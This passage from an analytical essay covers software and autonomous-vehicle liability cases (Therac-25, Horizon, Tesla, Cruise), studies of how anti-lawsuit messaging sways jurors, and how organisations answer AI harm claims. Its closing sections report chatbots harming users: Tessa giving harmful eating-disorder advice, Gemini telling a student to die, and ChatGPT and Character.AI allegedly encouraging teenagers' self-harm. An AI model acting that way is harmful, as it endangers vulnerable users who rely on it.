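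The best evidence on how much the typing mattered comes from an older model, the Therac-20, which contained the same bug. New students at the University of Chicago triggered the bug whenever a class began, because beginners make many mistakes and correct them in odd ways. The students blew fuses but hurt nobody, because the Therac-20 had protective circuits that did not depend on software. AECL had left these circuits out of the Therac-25.

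Hager found the fault ten months after the Marietta patient's complaint, and the FDA declared the machine defective three weeks later, on May 2, 1986. Hospitals kept using it with temporary precautions. In January 1987, a different bug caused it to overdose another patient in Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a safety check. The next month, the FDA told AECL to recommend ending routine use. Leveson and Turner think it was a serious mistake to assume that fixing one bug would prevent further accidents. They also don't blame the software alone, since managers had not followed up reports and engineers had removed the hardware safeguards.

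The Therac-25 case weakens one argument from the Audi dispute, that Pollard and Sussman's tests would have revealed a real electronic fault. AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day and found nothing because they typed too slowly. A failed attempt to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence against it unless the testers did what the user did. This doesn't show that the Audis had a hidden fault, and nobody has since found an equivalent of Hager's keystrokes for them.

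### The Post Office's Horizon system

Unlike Hager, who had the machine in his own building, the people who ran Britain's post office branches could not examine the system whose figures were used against them. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, which recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash it should hold. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, and the Post Office required them to make up any shortfall from their own money. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office and other prosecutors took more than 900 people to court based on Horizon's figures.

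Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in Llandudno, Wales, began reporting unexplained shortfalls in 2000. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Many other subpostmasters say that when they called the helpline, staff told them nobody else was having trouble. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting so that prosecutors would drop a theft charge. A subpostmaster who believed she was the only one had no reason to look for others and might well suspect herself or her assistants.

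The law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement because lawyers found it impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless someone produced evidence that it had not. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the machine, but subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's fault records to raise a doubt and had no access to them. The Ministry of Justice began reviewing the presumption in January 2025.

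When Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, was tried for theft in October 2010, her lawyers blamed the Horizon system and asked for more of its data. She was pregnant when the jury convicted her and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

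His suspicion had some basis, because *Computer Weekly* had published several subpostmasters' complaints in 2009, and a thief who read them could have used them as a defence. But an honest person with a faulty terminal would have made the same claim, so only the system's records could distinguish the two. Around the time of the Misra trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had created false discrepancies in about 60 branches. According to notes of the meeting, news of the bug could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The bug, known as the receipts and payments mismatch, comes first in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019).

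Bates and 554 others eventually sued as a group under a court order made in March 2017. Mr Justice Fraser gave two main judgments. In the first, in March 2019, he largely accepted the claimants' reading of the contract between subpostmasters and the Post Office. The second, on the software, followed that December and records that the Post Office had asked him to step down from the case in the middle of the trial (High Court (2019)).

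Two kinds of evidence did most to change the outcome. The first was Fujitsu's log of known errors and its thousands of records of individual faults, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The second was testimony that a branch's accounts could be altered remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done this, and Fujitsu's current staff had to correct their evidence during the trial. In the older version of Horizon, Fujitsu could insert a transaction that looked as if the subpostmaster had made it. Once that was known, a shortfall in the records was no longer good evidence that the subpostmaster had taken the money.

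Fraser found that the older version was "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful expert and factual evidence. Although they had represented the subpostmasters, Fraser's criticisms of the Post Office's witnesses support their conclusion.

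Some branch staff did miscount cash, and some did steal it. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions and quashed 39, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's data. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024, and ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people along with the innocent. By then, too much time had passed for anyone to tell them apart reliably.

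Fraser's judgment on the software came 19 years after Bates's first reports, and redress has taken longer. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but legal and funding costs left them only about £12 million to share. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. He left the question of who was responsible to a later volume. Bates settled his own claim in November 2025, and government payments had passed £1.2 billion by the end of that year.

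### Tesla and the missing crash data

Unlike a subpostmaster, who could do nothing about a bug in Horizon, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot can steer and brake. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal (2026)). The car hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

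Tesla replied that McGee was entirely to blame, because the law and the owner's manual both require the driver to stay in control. Nobody disputes that he was careless. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Unlike the Tyler operator's typing, his error was a real cause of the crash, since any attentive driver would have stopped.

Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the couple's lawyers found out what the car had detected. Immediately after the collision, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of its camera data to Tesla's servers, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone had probably deleted the copy on the servers too. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the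 data was corrupted. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the snapshot.

In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the Autopilot computer from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla proposed switching the computer on, but the hacker objected because this could start automatic updates and overwrite the evidence. That October, working from a copy, he found the data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along.

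Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the cost of recovering the data. Tesla has found crash data quickly in other cases. Fortune (2018) reported that within days of a fatal crash in California, the company announced that the dead driver had not had his hands on the wheel. At the time, federal investigators depended on manufacturers for such data because no common standard gave them access.

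Both sides could use the snapshot. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, yet had planned a path straight through them. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so even an immediate alarm might have come too late for a man looking at the floor. Tesla argued that the video proved McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs answered that the car should have warned him and should not have let him use Autopilot on that road.

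They also pointed to how Tesla had marketed the system. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage turned out to be staged. A company that advertises a car this way has reason to foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention.

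In August 2025 the jury attributed 67 percent of the fault to McGee's carelessness and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled separately. Tesla had previously won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, according to Thadani and Siddiqui.

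It is hard to tell how much the missing data influenced the jury. In its request for a new trial, Tesla discussed the dispute at length and called it irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking believed it had probably had a significant effect. If so, some of the $200 million may reflect the jurors' anger at how Tesla handled the evidence rather than any defect in Autopilot.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek (2026), which covers electric vehicles, reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement, which it says caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. That cap would reduce the total to about $170 million.

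Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from the Chamber, the American Tort Reform Association and two other trade groups, supports Tesla and attributes the crash to a "reckless driver". Florida law judges a design by what was possible and customary when the company made the product. The plaintiffs wanted the car to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watch the driver with a camera and brake for obstacles outside its lane. The brief's strongest argument is that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for off-road obstacles would cause false alarms, and that a car that stops unnecessarily can be hit from behind.

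The argument about braking is persuasive, but it applies less to the other two features, since restricting where Autopilot works would not make anyone brake suddenly. Industry custom is also a weak defence for a company that markets its product as far ahead of the industry.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But a company with a third of the fault could still have behaved outrageously, and it is for the appeals court to decide whether Tesla did. Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over its chatbot, has also filed arguments in the appeal. Electrek says those arguments overlap with a failed Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make driving systems. The U.S. Chamber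 of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### Cruise and the last 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, so there was no driver to blame when one of them injured a pedestrian. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. As the car did so, it dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

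Cruise told reporters that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman in front of its car, which had "braked aggressively" to reduce the impact. This was true, but it left out that the car had then dragged her. Cruise did not yet know about the dragging when it wrote the statement, but it kept giving the same account after its staff had seen the full video. When Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, employees played the video without mentioning the dragging. The department says it saw only the part up to the car's first stop.

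Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had interrupted the video at some of the meetings with officials. It concluded that the company's leaders had expected the video to inform officials without further explanation and had not intended to deceive anyone. It also blamed them for poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. A written report to federal safety officials had also left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that this report was false. The company paid a $500,000 fine.

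The human driver caused the first collision, and without it the Cruise car would not have hit the woman. But both cars injured her, and Cruise's account described only the human driver's part. The state obtained the full video within two weeks and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. The car's cameras had recorded everything, and the state could suspend the permits without waiting for a trial.

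## Whether messages about lawsuit abuse change verdicts, opinion and law

California could suspend Cruise's permits without a jury, so the decision didn't depend on what jurors think of people who sue. Most injured Americans do depend on jurors, and on lawyers who guess what jurors will do. Insurers and business groups spent decades trying to influence both with messages about lawsuit abuse. Their spending is evidence only that they expected the messages to work.

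### Experiments with mock jurors

Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, because the researcher decides who sees a message. In the best-known one, described in *Insurance Advertising and Jury Awards* (1979), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus asked mock jurors to decide an injury case. Those who had first read an insurer's advertisement about large awards gave less for pain and suffering than those who had not.

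That is what the insurers wanted, but someone who reads an advertisement and then a short case has little else to think about, whereas a real juror may have seen the advertisement months before hearing days of evidence. Greene (1990) reviewed the research on insurance advertisements and other media effects in *Media Effects on Jurors* and called much of it "rudimentary" and "speculative".

News about the case itself can also change verdicts. Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002), in *Pretrial publicity and civil cases*, found that people who read publicity against the defendant were more likely to find it liable than people who read a neutral article or publicity against the plaintiff. A judge's warning did not reduce the bias in a second experiment with 202 undergraduates. Publicity against the plaintiff helped the defendant, but to a lesser extent. At least among students reading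 about a trial, then, a company loses more from bad press than it gains from criticising the person suing it.

Stories about enormous awards may even backfire on the people who spread them. Judith Platania and Jessica Crawford, writing in The Jury Expert, tested this with 174 people, half students and half from the wider community. Each read either an unrelated article about drug testing or a news article about a man injured by a medical device, who had won $800,000, $4.75 million or $14.25 million depending on the version. Three days or three weeks later, they decided the case of a woman whose arm was crushed by a printing press and whose medical costs came to $34,000.

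People who had read about the $14.25 million award three days earlier gave the plaintiff an average of $1,286,000, while the averages in the other groups ranged from $96,000 to $226,000. Yet people who had read about an award of any size thought less of the plaintiff than those who had read about drug testing. Articles like those about Liebeck might therefore make jurors both more suspicious of plaintiffs and more generous to them, which supports MacCoun's doubt that exaggerated coverage helps reformers.

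The groups were small, however. The study split 174 people into eight groups, and only 70 percent of participants found the defendant liable, which leaves about 15 awards per group. The highest award, $5 million, would by itself raise the average in a group that size by about $333,000. The effect had also disappeared after three weeks, and real jurors seldom read about a similar case three days before a trial.

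*News media reporting on civil litigation and its influence on civil justice decision making* (Robbennolt and Studebaker, 2003) reviewed the research and concluded that news reports distort the picture of civil litigation and can influence outcomes "in various ways", but that many gaps remained. That caution still seems right. These experiments show that a message can change a judgment made soon afterwards, in a direction that depends on the message, but none of them tested the effect of seeing billboards for years.

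### Beliefs that jurors bring with them

If the campaigns had a lasting effect, it should appear in what people believe before a trial starts. Diamond, Saks and Landsman (1998), in *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages*, measured such beliefs in 1,042 jury-eligible adults from the Chicago area, then showed them a two-and-a-half-hour videotaped trial. Actors played out the case of Thomas Boyd, a plasterer who blamed his lung disease on a fireproofing spray. The spray's manufacturer blamed his smoking. The researchers adapted the script from real asbestos trials but changed the substance to beryllium so that publicity about asbestos would not affect the result.

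Fifty-one percent sided with Boyd. The best single predictor of a person's verdict was their answer, before the tape began, to a question about whether plaintiffs who win money generally get too much or too little. That answer explained 6.9 percent of the variation in verdicts, while ten background characteristics, including age, sex, race, income and education, together explained 5.4 percent. People who blamed smokers for their own illnesses also tended to favour the manufacturer. Jurors with firm views about patients who stop taking their pills could react similarly to Vance.

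These effects are modest. Random guessing would predict half the verdicts. Knowing which version of the trial a person had watched raised that to 57 percent, and adding everything the researchers had measured about the person raised it to 67 percent. The question about plaintiffs' money was also less reliable than it first appeared. When Diamond and colleagues repeated their full analysis on 20 random halves of the sample, the question was not among the five factors that stayed statistically significant in at least 10 of them.

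The study has a more basic limit, which its authors acknowledge. Nobody had asked people the same question before talk of a "litigation explosion" became common, so the campaigns may have created the belief or may have found it already there. (A grant from the drug company G.D. Searle paid for the research, though the authors say it imposed no restrictions.)

The results on award size are even harder to reconcile with the campaign argument. Greene, Goodman and Loftus (1991) had already examined how jurors' attitudes relate to awards in *Jurors' Attitudes About Civil Litigation and the Size of Damage Awards*. Diamond and colleagues found no systematic link: jurors who thought plaintiffs got too much were less likely to find for Boyd, but those who did find for him did not consistently award less. Loftus's advertisement, by contrast, had lowered the awards themselves. Both studies linked criticism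 of lawsuits to worse results for plaintiffs, but they don't confirm each other because Diamond's link was with verdicts and Loftus's effect was on award size.

### What real jurors said

Hans and Lofquist (1992), in *Jurors' Judgments of Business Liability in Tort Cases*, questioned 269 jurors from 36 trials involving businesses, all in one state court over one year. The jurors were sceptical of people who sued companies. When they explained their decisions, they said more about what the plaintiff had done and wanted than about what the business should have done. They often mentioned a litigation crisis and the importance of limiting awards.

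This is close to what the campaigns asked of jurors, and these jurors had sat on real cases. But they gave their reasons after the verdict, and people tend to make their reasons neater in hindsight. Some suspicion is also proper because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so a juror who begins by examining the plaintiff's story may be following the judge's instructions. The study also had no comparison group of jurors who had never heard of a litigation crisis, so it can't show where the suspicion came from.

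Jurors also expect a lot of companies. MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1997) describes experiments in which citizens on jury duty read about a defendant who was a poor individual, a wealthy individual or a corporation. Although the wealthy individual and the corporation had identical assets, jurors in the first experiment were more likely to find the corporation liable and made it pay more. MacCoun concluded that people give corporations greater responsibilities, rather than simply taking money from whoever has it. *Contested Role of the Civil Jury in Business Litigation* also finds that jurors hold companies to a higher standard but have no general prejudice against them. A juror can distrust the plaintiff and still expect the company to have been more careful.

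### Suits that nobody files

A message about lawsuit abuse can also keep claims out of court without changing any verdicts, if it changes what lawyers expect. Suppose a lawyer who would pay the costs and keep a third of any award is considering a claim worth $90,000. If the lawyer thinks the chance of winning is 60 percent, the expected fee is $18,000, and spending $15,000 on the case makes sense. If the lawyer comes to believe that jurors have turned hostile and lowers the estimate to 45 percent, the expected fee falls to $13,500, which is less than the case would cost. The lawyer then turns the client away, even though her injury and evidence haven't changed.

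This would not show up in court statistics. For example, lawyers might once have taken 60 of every 100 valid claims to trial and won 30. After a campaign, they might take only the 30 strongest and win 15. Plaintiffs would still win half of all trials, so a researcher who studied verdicts would find no change, even though 15 people who would once have won would now get nothing.

The effect on verdicts extends to claims settled out of court, because an insurer that expects small verdicts makes small offers. The insurers' 1953 advertisements told potential jurors that verdicts set the "going rate" for these settlements.

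Daniels, Martin and their colleagues at the American Bar Foundation (2013) drew on 151 interviews with plaintiffs' lawyers in Texas, 100 in the late 1990s and 51 in 2005 and 2006, and on mail surveys in 2000 and 2006. One lawyer wrote that insurers' "propaganda" had reduced verdicts, that adjusters then offered smaller settlements, and that he began to refuse cases he would once have accepted. He eventually closed his practice. Another avoided trials over soft tissue injuries, such as whiplash, because he thought jurors "start off with a presumption that the plaintiff's gold-digging".

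In the Southeast Texas Record's *New study criticizes tort reform in Texas, incites strong rebuke*, a supporter of Texas's tort reforms dismisses the research as interviews with trial lawyers who have "a vested interest in defeating tort reform". The lawyers do have that interest, and one whose income has fallen may prefer to blame advertisements. But one defence lawyer, who had no such motive, told Daniels and Martin that the campaigns were his "silent helper". He said the insurers who hired him had become unwilling to pay because juries had become tight with money. In 1999 another defence lawyer told a Houston jury that "the best tort reform is the 12 of you".

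None of these lawyers measured verdicts, so their accounts don't establish that the campaigns changed jurors. Their beliefs can still limit access to the courts, because a lawyer who wrongly believes that jurors have changed will turn away the same clients as one who is right.

New injury suits in Texas trial courts fell by about a quarter between 1995 and 2001, but filing data don't show why. Daniels and Martin (2016), in *Where Have All the Cases Gone*, point out that for car accidents, the most common kind of injury suit, the cases themselves are disappearing, not only the jury trials. But Texas also tightened its injury laws in 1995, which could account for some or all of the drop.

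DeVito and Jurs (2024), in *An Overreaction to a Nonexistent Problem*, separated the two by looking at what happened to filings when a legal cap on damages was removed. If caps alone had kept people out of court, filings should have risen sharply. They found no statistically significant change for injury suits overall, and medical malpractice filings kept falling. They read this as the first measurement of the non-legal effect that Daniels and Martin had described. The result is suggestive, but lawyers who have retrained or retired do not come back when a cap is removed, and those who remain may expect legislators to restore it. Either would hold filings down even if messages about lawsuit abuse had no effect.

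Vance's claim would be especially easy for a lawyer to turn down, because the lawyer would have to pay experts to study a new kind of product, with no going rate for similar claims to indicate what the case might earn.

### Public opinion

Polls show widespread distrust of jury awards, but they are poor evidence of its cause. In a 1986 survey for the insurer Aetna, about three times as many people thought jury awards were too large as thought they were too small. Saks (1998), in *Public Opinion about the Civil Jury*, attributes such results to limited knowledge, selective news coverage and interest groups' publicity. In one national poll, people most often named the news media as the source of their opinions, and only 6 percent named jury service.

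Saks also notes that polls from before the mid-1980s, including a 1982 Gallup survey, already found doubts about jurors' ability to set damages. This suggests that the distrust did not begin with the large campaigns of 1986. Insurers could still have caused it, since they had by then been advertising for almost thirty years.

Saks compared public opinion on juries to public opinion on the intelligence of aliens. In *Explaining the Public Wariness of Juries*, the law professor Albert Alschuler objects that Saks treats people as ignorant when they answer polls but wise when they serve on juries. Saks answers that jurors have heard the evidence. Liebeck's jurors are an example, since they were annoyed when they arrived but had been convinced by the time they left.

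Opinion may now be moving the other way. Simpson Thacher's *Behavioral Study Reveals Factors Underlying Growing Trend Of Inflated Jury Damage Awards* (2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American adults by the insurer Swiss Re. It found that people now see suing as a "social norm" instead of an extreme step. If so, decades of messages against lawsuits have failed to make suing shameful. Insurers blame lawyers' own advertising for high verdicts. But a former Connecticut legal ethics official quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *'$10 Million?* (2023) cites a study that found no connection between lawyers' advertisements and big awards. Both sides seem to believe the other's publicity has more effect than the research supports.

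### One victim or many

The form of a news story can influence whom people blame, even if nobody intended it to. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar described experiments in which people watched television news reports and then said who was responsible for a problem. Some saw an "episodic" report, which presented the problem through one person or event, and others saw a "thematic" report on the same problem, which covered trends and background. Viewers were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their own poverty after a report about one poor person. They were more likely to blame social conditions or the government after a report on poverty across the country.

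The effect did not hold for unemployment, which viewers tended to blame on society whichever kind of report they saw. Iyengar studied public problems, not injury claims, so applying his result to lawsuits is an inference. Jurors also have a named company they can blame, whereas a report on one poor person gave viewers no obvious alternative to blaming that person.

Still, the result suggests a difficulty for someone who sues alone. Her lawyer will want to tell her story in detail to win sympathy, but details such as the hour of the night, the earlier month without pills and the notice she tapped past can lead the audience to look for the cause in her. A report that users with epilepsy were stopping their medication at twice the usual rate would direct attention to the app. But such a report requires a pattern of cases, and the first claimant usually has only her own.

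Work on automated cars suggests that people may judge users of AI in a similar way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When both had erred, people blamed the human more. The jury in the Key Largo crash also blamed the human more, assigning 67 percent of the fault to McGee. It still ordered Tesla to pay a very large sum, so people who blame the user more may also hold the company liable.

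A chatbot is a less certain case, because its user is not steering a dangerous machine and may be a child or ill. The recent surveys of attitudes to lawsuits are of limited help, because the Swiss Re survey was not about AI and Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) studied what predicts attitudes to litigation against large corporations in general.

### The coffee case in Congress and the states

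Politicians used the coffee case. The verdict came in August 1994, and Representative Kasich told his version to the House in September. That month House Republicans also published the Contract with America, an election programme that promised limits on lawsuits. After Republicans won control of Congress, supporters of the limits cited Liebeck's award as proof that the legal system was out of control, while opponents cited her burns and McDonald's record of complaints as proof that it worked.

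The House passed a product liability bill in March 1995, and the Senate passed a narrower one in May. In March 1996 both houses agreed on a compromise that would have limited punitive damages in most product cases to the greater of $250,000 or twice the compensatory award. Under that limit, Liebeck's punitive award would have been about $320,000 instead of the $480,000 that Judge Scott allowed, unless the judge used an exception for especially bad conduct. President Clinton vetoed the bill that May, and the House failed to override the veto.

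The Senate votes provide little evidence that her case changed the outcome. In June 1994, seven weeks before the verdict, 57 senators voted to end the debate blocking an earlier product liability bill, three short of the number needed. In May 1995, 61 senators voted for the new bill. The coffee verdict came between those votes, but so did an election in which Republicans took the Senate. Daniels and Martin cite research describing fights over injury law as highly partisan, so the election could easily account for the four additional votes. Showing that the story mattered would require more specific evidence, such as a legislator who changed sides and cited the case as the reason, or larger shifts in districts where it had received more coverage.

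The Liebeck case is even less likely to have caused the damage caps in many states. California limited pain and suffering awards in malpractice cases to $250,000 in 1975, and other states passed limits in the mid-1980s, before the Liebeck case. Texas adopted a $250,000 malpractice cap in 2003. When Governor Rick Perry signed it, he said it removed lawyers' incentive to file "frivolous lawsuits". Deborah Hankinson, a Republican and former justice of the Texas Supreme Court, thought the cap was designed to stop people with legitimate claims.

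A cap of this kind limits strong claims as well as weak ones. It most affects people with little income to lose, such as children and retired people, because most of what they could recover is for pain and suffering. Texans then passed a constitutional amendment to protect such caps, with only about 51 percent of the vote. Even a message with a small effect could have decided a vote that close, but nobody has shown that one did.

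### A test of the campaigns

A convincing study would have to trace a campaign's effects from the advertisements to jury verdicts. Researchers could randomly choose 20 of 40 similar cities to receive a year of messages about lawsuit abuse. They would track all 40 from two years before the campaign to several years after it, recording how many injured people approached lawyers, how many the lawyers turned away, what insurers offered and what juries decided.

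They would also show the same videotaped trial to mock juries from every city. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* describes such experiments as less convincing when they leave out cross-examination or rely on students, so the tape would include both sides' questioning and the jurors would be ordinary citizens. Half would see a version with a strong claim against a chatbot company, and half a version with a weak one. If the messages hurt only the weak claim, that would suggest they made jurors more careful, as reformers hope. If they hurt the strong claim as much, the critics would be right that publicity discredits valid claims.

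An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers try to sway real juries for a year, but companies can advertise without such approval. Aetna came close to running the first half of such an experiment in 1988, when it tested a campaign only in St. Louis, Rochester, New Orleans and Denver from September to December. A researcher could still compare filings and verdicts in those cities, before and after those months, with the records of similar cities where the advertisements didn't run.

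## How AI companies and their allies have answered early claims

Insurers advertised against lawsuits in general, whereas AI companies have mostly responded to specific complaints in press statements and court filings. Researchers have begun to collect and compare these responses.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of an organisation that had built, used or regulated an AI system. It found six ways the organisations resisted.

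### Six ways to resist a claim

An organisation can deny responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he would get a fare adjustment, which the airline then refused to give him. Pi and colleagues write that Air Canada called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That wording comes from the Canadian tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, so the airline may have put it less bluntly. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt.

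An organization can also deny or play down the harm. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. When a user complained that Tessa gave harmful advice, a vice-president of the charity accused the user of making it up. The charity admitted the problem only after public pressure and evidence confirming the complaint, and it suspended Tessa in June. This is the clearest example in the study of an attack on a person who complained.

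Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, disputed that it could be sued, saying an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York. The court disagreed. Other organisations defend their choice of system. In August 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" and "dependable", although it had lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades. His government dropped the algorithm within days.

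Organizations accused of harm have sometimes responded with secrecy or delay. When disabled residents of Idaho challenged cuts to their care budgets in 2012, the state said the formula behind the cuts was a trade secret. The residents argued instead that the state had denied them any fair chance to contest the decision. A 2017 settlement required Idaho to replace the formula, and in March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt because it still had not complied. Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for intrusive monitoring of workers and continued the monitoring in the meantime.

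Pi and colleagues assign codes to each case, usually two. Adding up those codes gives these totals:

| Strategy | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Defending the system as the right choice | 20 |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 |
| Denying responsibility | 15 |
| Denying or playing down the harm | 15 |
| Restricting who can bring a challenge, or where | 9 |
| Conceding little, or late | 6 |

None of the six strategies is to accuse the claimant of wanting money. The researchers drew their categories from the cases, so this accusation would probably be among them if organisations had often made it in public.

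The totals are a poor guide to how often AI companies behave this way. Pi and colleagues searched an incident database for words such as "lawsuit", "protest" and "accuse", added disputes from earlier studies and the press, and kept 43 of 87 candidates. They stopped when further cases added nothing new. This is a reasonable way to find the kinds of response that exist, but a company that apologises and pays promptly gives people little reason to protest, so its case is unlikely to be in the sample. The totals also cover public bodies, which made up more than a third of the organisations.

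A response can be right even when researchers code it as protecting the technology. Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after officers relied on a false facial recognition match and arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant. Pi and colleagues code his explanation this way, but they accept that such explanations are sometimes valid. Arresting someone based on a software match is poor police work, even if the software is also bad.

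### Counts of a thousand incidents or more

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, covered many more cases in less detail. They took the 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run collection of AI incidents, and used a language model to record what happened after each incident. Those responsible made a public statement in 51 percent of cases. Only 6 percent of entries mentioned compensation, and in 4 percent someone withdrew the product or feature.

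The figures only loosely support the conclusion that companies make statements but do not pay compensation. The 51 percent combines apologies with explanations, so it does not show how many organisations denied the harm. The collection relies on news reports, which often miss private settlements, and it includes controversies in which there may have been nobody to compensate. In a test of 200 incidents, the model agreed with human coders on 87 percent of actions, which is accurate enough for a common response but leaves a figure as low as 6 percent uncertain. Almost all of the entries also predate the chatbot injury suits.

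Outright denial looks rare in the largest study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). Of 9,705 entries from three incident databases, 6,893 had responses that could be classified. Only 3.3 to 4.4 percent of those responses involved denial or avoidance, depending on the database.

The true share of denials is probably higher, as the researchers acknowledge. They used one article per entry, typically the first linked report, which may have appeared before the company replied. Their software searched for steps taken to deal with the harm, so a flat denial could easily drop out before classification. They also meant to count a company's legal defence as litigation instead of denial. Neither study gives a reliable rate of denial, because Pi and colleagues found resistance by looking for disputes, and Popchanovska and colleagues found remedies by looking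 for them.

Companies can also be judged by what they disclose without waiting for a complaint. Those that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about material risks, which are risks a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and afterwards. In half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to public information. The companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves.

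An injured user may learn very little even from a disclosed risk. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already mentioned that general type of risk. But a company that leaves a harm out of its filings is not necessarily hiding it. The test under securities law is whether the harm could cost investors money, and one user's injury may not meet that test until many users sue.

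### The chatbot suits to December 2026

Many users and relatives of users have now sued AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* under the First Amendment. It argued mainly that the Constitution also protects people's right to receive speech, so making the company pay for a chatbot's words would restrict what its millions of users could read. This argument did not require a chatbot to have rights. Pi and colleagues describe it poorly when they list it as a case of blaming the AI, as if the company had presented the bot as a human speaker.

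In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she would not yet hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) says she rejected the speech argument, which is slightly too strong because she could have returned to it later. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are secret, and the speech question remains open.

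Bloomberg Government reports that Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and encouraged him to harm himself.

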